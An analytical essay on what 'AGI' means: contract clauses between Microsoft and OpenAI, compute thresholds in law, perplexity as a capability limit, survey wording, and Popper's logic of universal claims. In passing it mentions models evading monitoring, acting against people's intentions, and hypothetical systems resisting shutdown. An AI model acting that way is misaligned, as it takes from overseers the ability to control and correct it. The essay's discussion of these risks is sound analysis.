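Rudolf Carnap had a more practical attitude to defective concepts. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he described *explication*, which means replacing a loose everyday concept with a more exact one for a particular purpose. People once used "fish" for almost any animal that lived in water, including whales. Zoologists introduced a narrower concept that left whales out because it was more useful, not because they had discovered that earlier speakers were using the word incorrectly.

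Carnap gave four criteria for a good replacement concept. It should be similar enough to the old concept to take over most of its uses, and it should be exact, fruitful and as simple as the other three allow. By "fruitful" he meant useful for stating many general laws. For example, zoologists can make many general claims about fish in the narrow sense, such as how they breathe, that would be false if whales were included.

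The definitions of AGI do well on different criteria. Legg and Hutter's formula is exact once someone has chosen a reference machine, but no one can know the scores it gives real systems. The Charter's definition is close to what many people mean by AGI, but it is very imprecise. Hendrycks and colleagues' test is more exact but further from the ordinary idea of AGI, since many educated adults would probably fail it.

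None of these definitions has yet proved fruitful in Carnap's sense, which means being useful for stating many general laws. A definition based on paid work could cover a single model, a team of specialized programs and a system with a design nobody has thought of yet. These may have little in common besides their effect on the labor market, so few interesting laws may hold for all of them. A claim such as "no AGI is controllable" needs a definition that covers systems sharing whatever makes them hard to control. Being good at paid work might be related to that, but someone would have to show it.

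On this approach, "Is Astra really AGI?" has no answer until someone specifies a purpose. The term may also have several good replacements. Carnap concluded that "probability" stood for two concepts, the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event. An economist and a psychologist could likewise use different concepts of AGI without either being mistaken.

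Carnap's approach works less well when people with conflicting interests all have to accept one definition. Aguilera Briones therefore suggests asking who wrote a definition, who profits from it, who decides whether a system meets it and who can change it. A company might choose an exact definition because its next product will meet it.

Each of the four accounts explains part of the argument about Astra. Vagueness explains why the argument became heated only recently, and Chalmers's test separates the arguments about words from those about what Astra can do. Gallie's account fits Johnson's objection best, because she and OpenAI differ over values. Carnap's account is the most useful for anyone who has to make a decision.

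### Whether to drop the term

Some researchers would rather stop using AGI as a goal. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors argued in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that the term creates an illusion of consensus, because people who share the word assume that they share an aim. They argued that it also makes bad science more likely, since researchers can't properly test progress toward an unspecified goal. They were also concerned that the promise of a system that can do everything lets people put off deciding what they want AI to do, a problem they call "generality debt". They recommended that researchers set specific goals, pursue many different ones, and involve more people in choosing them.

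Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reached a related conclusion in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test was unmistakable and had immediate consequences. They expect AI's effects to depend on its adoption, which could take decades, so they see no level of capability at which the world would suddenly change. They think businesses and governments can't determine what to do from a company's announcement that it has built AGI.

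The Astra launch mostly bears this out. An employer who heard Brockman's remarks still had to find out whether the model could do a particular job. OpenAI restricted what Astra would do for ordinary users because it judged that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, a more specific finding that didn't require calling the model AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that no threshold will bring sudden change, but they could be wrong. If AI became able to do all of the research needed to improve AI, progress might speed up sharply. Even then, "AI that can do all AI research" would describe the threshold better than "AGI".

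One reason to keep the term is that breadth can matter in itself. Brockman told Stratechery that AI systems used to need a purpose-built connection to each piece of software, and that a model able to use a screen, keyboard and mouse is almost a "universal connector". A list of the programs Astra can operate would omit the important fact that nobody has to prepare the model for the next one. A word for systems with broad abilities is useful because it conveys what such a list leaves out.

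A loose term can also be useful when its subject is far off. Someone planning for the next 20 years may want to consider very capable general systems without guessing which ability will come first. The term also appears in decades of forecasts and warnings, which readers need some way to connect with current systems.

Dropping the term might not achieve much. If critics stopped using it, companies would probably continue, and would then have more influence over what it means. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever controls the definition controls when people can say that AGI has arrived, which can affect share prices and regulation. On this view, it would be better for public institutions to develop the ability to challenge and revise the definitions that companies offer them.

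The critics have the better argument about verdicts on a particular system. Someone who knows Astra's scores, and the setup and cost behind them, learns nothing more from hearing that it is AGI. Anyone who still wants to use the word can say which definition they mean. The term is harder to replace in claims about systems that nobody has built, because those systems have no scores to cite.

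## Tests, thresholds and dates that replace the term in contracts, laws and forecasts

People who write contracts need terms that can be judged met or unmet on a particular day. For almost seven years, Microsoft and OpenAI had an agreement in which large sums of money depended on when AGI arrived, and then they removed the condition. Legislators have mostly regulated AI without using the term "AGI". Forecasters still ask when AGI will come, and their results depend heavily on how they word the question.

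### The clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and provided computing infrastructure in exchange for access to its technology, as The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* recounts. OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that this phrase reflected a condition that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

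The contract became public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. According to a short news item, *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, it uses the definition of AGI from OpenAI's Charter with one change, from "highly autonomous systems" to "a highly autonomous system". Under the singular wording, a company can't reach AGI by counting several specialized programs together. Other ambiguities remained, such as whether "most" refers to jobs or to pay. OpenAI's public description of its corporate structure left the decision to its own board. The clause contained no test for the board to apply, and OpenAI would benefit from a finding that AGI had been reached.

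In December 2024 The Information reported a second definition, from a 2023 agreement, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Profits can be measured, so this test was easier to apply than the Charter's definition. But someone would still have had to estimate any profits that a system was able to generate but hadn't yet.

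The profit test made commercial sense because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay the early investors in full. But it was a poor measure of intelligence. A company might earn $100 billion from a mediocre model with a billion subscribers, and a brilliant system might never earn that much if competitors sold similar ones and drove down the price.

Under the third version, announced in OpenAI's *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (2025), an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI that OpenAI made. The two companies did not disclose the panel's members, criteria or definition of AGI, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. The panel addressed the board's conflict of interest, but outsiders could no longer read the standard and guess what the decision would be.

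The October 2025 agreement also reduced how much depended on that verdict. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 even if AGI came first. Its rights to research, meaning OpenAI's confidential methods, would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. The table compares the outcomes under that agreement if the panel had verified AGI in 2028, or never, with the terms that replaced it in April 2026.

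| | October 2025 terms, AGI verified in 2028 | October 2025 terms, AGI never verified | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | through 2032 | through 2032 | through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of those rights | ends in 2028 | continues | already ended |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | end in 2028 | end after 2030 | not mentioned in the announcement |
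| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | ends in 2028, with some payments later | continues, with no end date announced | through 2030, up to a cap |

Under the October agreement, Microsoft's models would also be subject to compute thresholds if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declared AGI. These thresholds were well above the computing power used to train the leading models of the time.

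In February 2026, as OpenAI announced new funding and partners, OpenAI and Microsoft tried to reassure people that their relationship was intact. They wrote in their *Joint Statement* (OpenAI, 2026) that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining its arrival were unchanged, but they did not publish the definition.

Two months later the condition was gone. In *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, though the announcement doesn't mention AGI.

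The immediate reason OpenAI and Microsoft stopped tying payments to AGI seems to have been a conflict over cloud sales, not the difficulty of defining the term. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service and Microsoft feared that this would breach their contract. Under the new terms, Microsoft gave up exclusivity, and OpenAI can no longer end the payments early by reaching AGI. Both companies can now work out in advance when the payments will stop.

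Just over four months after the change, Brockman said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Under the October terms, a formal declaration of AGI could have triggered a review by the panel and, if the panel agreed, ended the revenue share. Under the April terms, a declaration would not have affected the payments.

### Laws with and without the term

The US defense authorization act for 2026 uses the phrase "artificial general intelligence" but doesn't define it. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (U.S. Congress, 2025) creates a committee of senior defense officials to plan for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The section defines only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem".

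An earlier U.S. Senate bill, *S. 2604* (2025), defined AGI as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems designed for specific tasks. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, confirms that the enacted text leaves the term undefined.

The lack of a definition of AGI probably does little harm, because the committee's job is to analyze, develop policy and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. It can study several kinds of system without deciding which are AGI. But a law that fined companies for building AGI without a permit would need a definition, so that companies could tell whether they were about to break the law.

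Laws that impose duties on developers therefore tend to use other categories. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to "general-purpose AI models", which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Despite the similar name to AGI, a model doesn't have to match people at anything to qualify. The Act adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which include any model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to judge, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself.

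California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Its strictest requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small laboratory and a large company could therefore train identical models and have different obligations.

A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed to train a language model at six times the number of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about

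6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

It would be above the European threshold but below the Californian one. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, which is an advantage over any test that requires a finished model.

Compute thresholds become less effective as developers learn to achieve the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model just above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 2026 could be matched in 2029 with one-eighth of the compute, or about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, in many cases far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that these include models that advanced the state of the art. Some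 of the most capable models may therefore not be "frontier models" under California's law, unless fine-tuning takes them over the threshold.

Members of the US Congress have since proposed giving a regulator more discretion. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, none of which had become law by early December. Each would set up evaluations and let the government block models it found dangerous. The power to block a model would depend on what evaluators found, so the government could block a dangerous model that wasn't AGI.

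The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. That rule alone wouldn't cover models that a company uses only internally. 机器之心 describes three such models, from August, September and November 2026, on charts that Anthropic published. The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which would need a measure of capability.

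### Measuring how far AI exceeds people

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew.

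OpenAI favors *perplexity* as a measure of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model predicts three words in turn and gives the words that actually appear probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. These correspond to 1, 2 and 3 bits of surprise, an average of 2 bits. The perplexity is 2² = 4, which means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often report the average surprise itself, called the *loss*.

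OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argued that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. Perplexity directly measures how well the model predicts text. A commenter from METR, an organization that tests AI models, pointed out that developers can improve perplexity through better methods as well as more hardware, so it should stay useful longer than a compute threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the post in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

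But a limit *relative to people* needs a human score, and perplexity doesn't supply a useful one because people are bad at guessing the next word. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models of the time did better than people. By this measure AI passed humans years ago, when it was still plainly worse at most jobs. Perplexity can rank models, but relating a given score to human ability at anything else would require separate evidence.

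Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), raised different objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and called loss an excellent research tool, but pointed out that it covers only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. According to Kaplan's figures, reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was more capable.

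Kaplan also expects developers to find ways around such a limit. They could adjust training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Or they could shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

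The first objection is the strongest because it is based on actual models that the limit would have ranked in the wrong order. Kaplan's alternatives are closer to what people fear but harder to measure. With perplexity, rival companies at least have a single number to compare, if they all use the same text and keep it out of their training data.

OpenAI's post doesn't specify the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That describes the post fairly, though the idea could still lead to a real limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. If companies agreed on a test for that, they could stop at the threshold without settling how much smarter than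 people a model was.

### Forecasts and the wording of the question

Forecasters can define AGI however they choose, but their wording can move the expected date by decades. For example, in a 2023 survey published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues asked one group of AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked another group when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*, which they called full automation of labor.

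The first question, about tasks, produced a median forecast of 2047, with a 10 percent chance by 2027, as Aguilera Briones notes. The second, about occupations, produced a median of 2116. Yet occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation at about the same time. Both groups were told to consider feasibility rather than adoption, so slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap.

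The occupation group may have given later dates because they had first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may make it easier to think of obstacles. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual had to contradict themselves, but the two averages can't both be good estimates of what is nearly the same event. The gap is also much larger than the effect of a year of rapid progress. Between the 2022 survey and the 2023 one, which followed the release of ChatGPT, the median for tasks moved only 13 years, from 2060 to 2047. These dates are now mainly of historical interest, but the effect of wording is a reason for caution about newer forecasts.

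Wording choices within one question can also have opposite effects on how hard a milestone is to reach. A survey might ask, for example, when AI will surpass professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Leaving out physical jobs makes the milestone easier to reach, while the 90th-percentile standard makes it harder. The word "every" makes it harder still, because a single occupation where AI falls short can delay the date.

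A survey question can also include the assumption that the milestone comes this century, which makes the dates earlier than in unconditional forecasts. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40 percent chance of reaching it by 2050 and an 80 percent chance by 2100. Given that it happens this century, the chance by 2050 is 40 ÷ 80 = 50 percent, so the forecaster's conditional median is 2050. Without the assumption, the chance by 2050 is 40 percent, so the median is later. A median of 2047 from such a survey would therefore not show agreement with the AI researchers' 2047, which did not rest on that assumption.

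Public forecasting sites have to go further, because someone must eventually declare which forecasts were right. A long-running question on the site Metaculus asks when the first general AI system will be publicly announced, and its resolution rules require a single system to do four things:

- pass a two-hour conversation test in which expert judges try to expose it as a machine, using text, images and audio
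- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, when connected to suitable robotic hardware
- answer at least 90 percent of questions correctly on average across a large academic test, with at least 75 percent in every subject
- solve at least 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt

Most of these conditions are much easier to check than the Charter's definition, but the car requirement can largely determine the forecast date. Someone who expects AI to do all office work by 2030 and robots to remain clumsy until 2040 should give a late date here and an early one for a question about non-physical occupations. The rules also still require judgment, since the site's administrators decide whether a conversation test was well designed.

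OpenAI has also set a date for an event it hasn't defined. Altman and Pachocki set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would "define what that means" at that point, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin*. Outsiders can't assess how likely OpenAI is to meet that goal until they know what would count as meeting it.

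### Choosing between a date, a threshold and a panel

A fixed date suits a contract about money because the parties can estimate what being wrong would cost them. If OpenAI's systems transform the economy in 2028, OpenAI will still owe Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, but the cap limits the cost. In a safety rule, it is a serious flaw that a date doesn't depend on what AI systems can do. A ban that expired in 2030 would end then even if nobody had learned how to make the banned systems safe.

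A compute threshold is more useful for safety, since developers can know before training whether a model will be subject to extra duties. It works best as a first filter, followed by capability tests, and the European Act's exceptions allow for some of this. The main danger is a model that falls below the threshold but is still capable enough to do harm. Officials can lower the threshold as methods improve, but then it depends partly on their judgment of which models are dangerous.

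A panel can consider evidence that nobody anticipated when they wrote the contract, such as GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on the same test. But its members may apply their own definitions of AGI. Had OpenAI formally declared AGI in September 2026 under the old terms, panelists who shared Mike Knoop's view of the evidence would have rejected the declaration, while those who shared Jensen Huang's would have accepted it. Publishing the criteria in advance would have reduced this problem, as would a fixed end date like the one in the October 2025 agreement, under which Microsoft's research rights ended after 2030 at the latest, whatever the panel decided.

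## What a universal claim says that a list of named cases does not

A date or a compute threshold can replace "AGI" in a contract because the contract only has to settle who owes what, and when. The claim that no AGI can be controlled is meant to cover much more, including systems nobody has designed yet. *Restatement* replaces such a claim with claims about named systems at stated dates, such as GPT-6 Astra in a particular test setup in September 2026. This makes checking easier because it is clear what evidence would count, but it loses part of the original claim. Philosophers of science identified that part long before debates about AGI, when they tried to explain how a law of nature differs from a record of observations.

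### Strict and numerical universality

Karl Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) distinguishes two kinds of universal statement that are written the same way in formal logic: for every x, if x is an F, then x is a G. The statement that all human beings now living on Earth are no taller than, say, eight feet is *numerically universal*. Given enough time, someone could replace it with a list of every living person's height. The statement that all harmonic oscillators (idealized vibrating systems) have at least a certain minimum energy is *strictly universal*. No list could replace it, because it covers an unlimited number of oscillators at every place and time.

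Flemming Steen Nielsen's *Popper on Strict and Numerical Universality* gives a plainer pair of Popper's examples. "The paths of all thrown stones are parabolas" is strictly universal, while "the paths of all thrown stones measured so far are parabolas" is numerically universal. Claims about AI come in similar pairs. "No language model can do this" covers every language model that anyone will ever build, while "no language model built before December 2026 can do this" covers only those built before that date. The list of cases for the second claim would be finite, but it would be very long, because each model can run with many different tools, and hard to complete, because companies keep some models to themselves.

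Popper tells the two kinds apart by looking for proper names, which a strictly universal statement doesn't need. Dates count as proper names, because a calendar starts from one particular event, so adding "before December 2026" to a claim makes it numerically universal even if it covers a million systems. Wording alone doesn't always show which kind a statement is. Popper's example is "pasteurized", which can mean "treated as Louis Pasteur advised" or "heated to 80 degrees Celsius for ten minutes", and only the first meaning depends on a name. Similarly, "language model" can mean the models that companies have released or anything that learns by predicting text, and people often switch between these meanings in the middle of an argument.

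A list also can't supply the meaning of a general term. Nielsen reports Popper's argument that if "dog" meant only Fido, Candy and Tiffin, then "Chunky is a dog" would be false whatever Chunky was like, because Chunky isn't on the list. If "AGI" meant the systems on a list from 2026, nothing built in 2027 could be AGI. To ask whether the next system is AGI, we need to define AGI by its properties.

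Observation can also refute a strictly universal statement but can't prove it. Popper compared laws of nature to prohibitions. The conservation of energy, for example, amounts to "there is no perpetual motion machine". One working machine would refute it, but nobody can search all of space and time to confirm it. The reverse is true of "there is" statements, since a single white raven proves that white ravens exist, but no number of black ones proves that they don't. So one controllable AGI would refute "no AGI can be controlled", but a thousand controllable ones would not refute "some AGI can't be controlled".

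### Laws and accidents

A strictly universal statement can be true by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* illustrates this with the claims that no gold sphere is a mile or more across and that no uranium sphere is that large.

"No gold sphere is a mile wide" and "no uranium sphere is a mile wide" are probably both true of the whole universe for all time, and neither contains a proper name. Nothing about gold prevents a sphere that size, but a uranium one could never exist because it would exceed the critical mass, beyond which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. The statement about uranium is therefore arguably a law, and the one about gold is an accident.

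A law supports *counterfactuals*, which are claims about what would happen if things were different, and an accidental generalization doesn't. For example, someone who melted enough gold together would get a very large sphere, but someone who tried the same with uranium would fail.

A universal claim about AI can be true by accident or because no exception is possible. Perhaps nobody will ever build a language model with exactly 123,456,789,123 parameters, but anyone with enough money could. By contrast, no model with a billion bits of memory can store every possible two-billion-bit file without loss, because there are more such files than states of the memory. This limit applies even to models nobody will ever build, so a developer can know before trying that the attempt would fail.

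Popper's test for proper names does not separate laws from accidents. The statement about gold mentions no particular place or time and still isn't a law. Galileo's law of free fall, that bodies falling near the Earth's surface accelerate at 9.8 meters per second squared, mentions the Earth by name and arguably is one. Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes laws from accidents. David Lewis thought that laws are the generalizations in whichever summary of everything that happens best balances simplicity with how much it covers. David Armstrong thought that a law is a real connection between properties, so that being uranium makes a sphere stay small. Bas van Fraassen denied that there are any laws of nature. Whichever of them is right, scientists and engineers rely on the distinction, as when a bridge designer has to know what a beam would do under a load it has never carried.

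### What a list tells us about the next system

Suppose that testers have tried to switch off 50 AI systems by December 2026 and have succeeded every time. This record is consistent with the 51st system either resisting or complying. To deduce anything about the 51st system, we would have to add a premise, either that no further systems will ever exist or that something which made the first 50 comply will also be true of the next. The first premise is false, and the second is a claim about a cause, which the list of cases doesn't include.

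This applies equally to optimists and pessimists. Fifty systems that resisted would not, by themselves, settle anything about the next one either.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1954 that a list of instances, however long, supports a general claim only if the claim is *lawlike*, meaning that it would be a law if it were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an apparent counterexample, in which someone flips a fair coin ten times and the first nine flips land heads. This raises the chance that all ten land heads from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, so the nine flips seem to support that general claim. But they raise its probability only by ruling out nine ways it could be false. They give no information about the tenth flip, which still has a 1 in 2 chance of landing heads.

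Similarly, each time an AI system on a list fails a test, the claim "every system built by 2030 will fail" can become more probable simply because fewer systems are left that could pass. Someone who sees that probability rise may mistake the increase for evidence about how the next system will do.

Goodman's rule is too strict, though. Suppose a room contains 100 men, and the first 50 we ask are all third sons. We could reasonably expect the next man to be a third son too, although "all the men in this room are third sons" could never be a law. The men are presumably in the room together for a reason, such as a meeting of a club for third sons. The encyclopedia concludes that what a case supports depends on what else we believe. A list of AI systems can therefore be good evidence about the next one if we have reason to think it will resemble them in the relevant way. Such reasons are usually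 weaker for AI than for stones, because developers are trying to make the next system different.

### Restating a claim step by step

Anyone who wants to restate a universal claim has to fix five things:

1. the *property*, such as failing a certain test, with a pass mark
2. the *domain*, meaning which systems the claim is about
3. the *quantifier*: all of them, most of them, or some
4. the *conditions*, including the test setup and any limits on time or money
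5. the *date*

The last step is to compare what the old and new claims rule out. Popper defined the *empirical content* of a statement as the set of possible observations that would contradict it, so a claim that rules out more has more content.

"Language models cannot solve novel abstract puzzles" is a good claim to practice on. A natural test is ARC-AGI-2, the second version of François Chollet's colored-grid puzzles, which keeps the original format but uses a new and larger set of tasks (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent on it.

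The property needs to be defined first. Taken literally, "cannot solve" means that a language model gets every such puzzle wrong, and o3 had already refuted that by scoring 3 percent. People who made the claim must have meant that language models do badly, so it needs a pass mark. The table uses two, 5 percent and 50 percent. It also shows what happened to each version of the claim after November 2026, when GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted.

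| Claim about ARC-AGI-2 | What it rules out | Effect of GPT-6.2 Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| No language model will ever score above 5 percent | any higher score, by any language model at any time | refuted |
| No language model will ever score above 50 percent | any score above 50, by any language model at any time | refuted |
| No language model available in May 2025 could score above 5 percent | a higher score by a model from a finite list | none |
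| No language model available in May 2025 could score above 50 percent | a score above 50 by a model from that list | none |
| o3 scored 3 percent in May 2025 | any other result for o3 in that test | none |

The statement about o3 is still true and will stay true. It survived because it never covered GPT-6.2 Astra.

Popper used a similar set of examples, about whether the orbits of planets, or of all heavenly bodies, are circles or ellipses. A claim can have more content because it is more universal (all heavenly bodies, not just planets) or because it is more precise (circles, which are a special kind of ellipse). Anyone who believes the first claim in the table has to accept the next three, because it is both the most universal and the most precise. But "no language model will ever score above 50 percent" does not imply that o3 scored 3 percent, only that it scored 50 or less, because the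 universal claim covers more systems but is less precise about o3. So restating a universal claim as a claim about a named system can add information as well as remove it.

The two claims about models available in May 2025 are a useful middle ground, but o3's result doesn't establish either. Someone would have to test the other models on the list, or give a reason to think o3 was the best of them.

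The choice of domain can decide when a claim fails. ARC Prize reported that the best entry in its 2025 competition scored 24 percent on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at 20 cents per puzzle. If that program counts as a language model, it refuted the 5 percent version within months. Faisal reported that by December 2026 four teams had passed 85 percent on the private puzzles, and the best had reached 91.25 percent. That month, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) described a system that scored 87.22 on the competition's public leaderboard without internet access. It uses an open-source language model to run several agents, which write small programs to transform the grids, test them and revise the answers. Frieder credits the score to many design choices working together. A defender of the original claim could reply that the whole system solved the puzzles, not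 the language model. That is fair if the claim was about models on their own, but the defender should have said so beforehand.

Another possible defense is that the puzzles were no longer novel by late 2026, because developers had had a year and a half to train on similar ones. This is partly right, since the systems had already seen puzzles of the same type, though not the private puzzles themselves. A restated claim could address this by requiring puzzles of a type that didn't exist when the developers trained the model. But it would then be about a different ability, and o3's 3 percent might not be the right evidence for it.

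The quantifier also matters. If 19 out of 20 language models fail a test, "most language models fail" is true. That is useful to someone choosing a model at random, but people don't choose models that way. For someone worried about what AI can do, the important fact is that some model can pass, and one model passing is enough to prove it.

People usually quote a dated score to support a broader claim. In *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one writer cited o3's score and another model's inability to play hangman as strong evidence that AGI was not very near. The score alone couldn't support that conclusion, and the argument also relied on the writer's view that progress on problems like these was slow or nonexistent. That view turned out to be wrong, at least for ARC-AGI-2, though the conclusion could still be right under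 a demanding enough definition of AGI.

### Claims about an empty class

A claim about AGI that covers only systems built by a certain date may apply to nothing. Under a strict definition, no system built so far is AGI. The sentence "every AGI built so far is uncontrollable" is then true because there is no AGI to serve as a counterexample, and "every AGI built so far is controllable" is true for the same reason. Such statements, which logicians call *vacuously true*, rule out nothing about how an AGI behaves.

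If no AGI has existed, the sentence about uncontrollable AGI is empty. It would also be misleading in conversation, since most listeners would assume that there had been at least one. On Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, the sentence is not empty, because it is about real products.

A statement about an empty class can still be useful. According to Newton's first law, a body with no forces acting on it doesn't accelerate. No such bodies exist, because gravity reaches everywhere, yet physicists use the law constantly. "All plaid pandas weigh five pounds" is also vacuously true, but nobody has any use for it. The law is useful because it is part of a theory that predicts what a body would do if the forces on it were smaller or absent, while the claim about pandas isn't part of any such theory.

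"No AGI can be controlled" might turn out to be like Newton's law, informative even though no such system exists, if someone could explain why any system with certain abilities would escape control. Restating it as a claim about every AGI built so far removes the part that could be informative. When a class is empty, it is better to restate the reasons for the claim and test them on existing systems.

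### Claims with no quantifier

Many claims about AGI, such as "AGI is uncontrollable", don't include "all", "most" or "some". These claims are *generics*, statements about a category that don't specify how many of its members they cover. Generics allow exceptions to varying degrees, which makes them hard to refute and easy to misunderstand.

*A Problem for Generic Generalisations in Scientific Communication* (Bowker, 2022) examines a case from the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020 Daniel Koch, a Swiss public health official, said grandparents could hug their grandchildren because children are not infectious. Some news outlets took Koch to mean that children never spread the virus, and others that they seldom do. The difference hardly mattered for hugging, which would be reasonable on either reading. But people also quoted the remark in arguments about reopening schools. If children never spread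 the virus, there was no reason to keep schools closed on their account, but if they seldom did, hundreds of them in one building might still be a risk.

"AGI is uncontrollable" can cause the same trouble. It might mean that no AGI could ever be controlled, or that AGI usually couldn't be. Both readings suggest that an AGI shouldn't be released tomorrow without safeguards, but they have different implications for whether to pay for research on controlling AGI. Such research would be pointless if control were impossible, but could be extremely valuable if control were merely rare.

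Bowker points out that the obvious remedy, adding a quantifier every time, can lose information. "Most people with disease X develop disease Y" could be true just because almost everyone develops Y, whereas the generic "People with disease X develop disease Y" suggests a lawlike connection between X and Y. Bowker would keep generics and have speakers think about which other questions they might seem to be answering. Koch, for example, could have said that children with COVID-19 pose a low risk to their grandparents. For claims about AI, it seems better still to give the count and the suspected cause separately, so that people can check each.

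A recent experiment measured how differently people read generics. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 192 laypeople and 240 experts 18 one-sentence research conclusions, half from psychology and half from biomedicine. (The experts had graduate or professional degrees, and most were psychologists or biomedical researchers.) The researchers also collected 50 sets of responses each from the chatbots ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared in one of three forms:

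- a generic, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"
- the same conclusion in the past tense
- a hedged version, with "might" or "the study suggests that"

Participants rated on five-point scales how widely each conclusion applied, from only the people studied to everyone. They also rated how credible it was and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it. Overall, they rated past-tense conclusions 0.36 points lower than generics on how widely they applied, and hedged conclusions 0.30 points lower. They found past-tense conclusions only 0.05 points more credible than generics, and hedged ones 0.14 points less credible.

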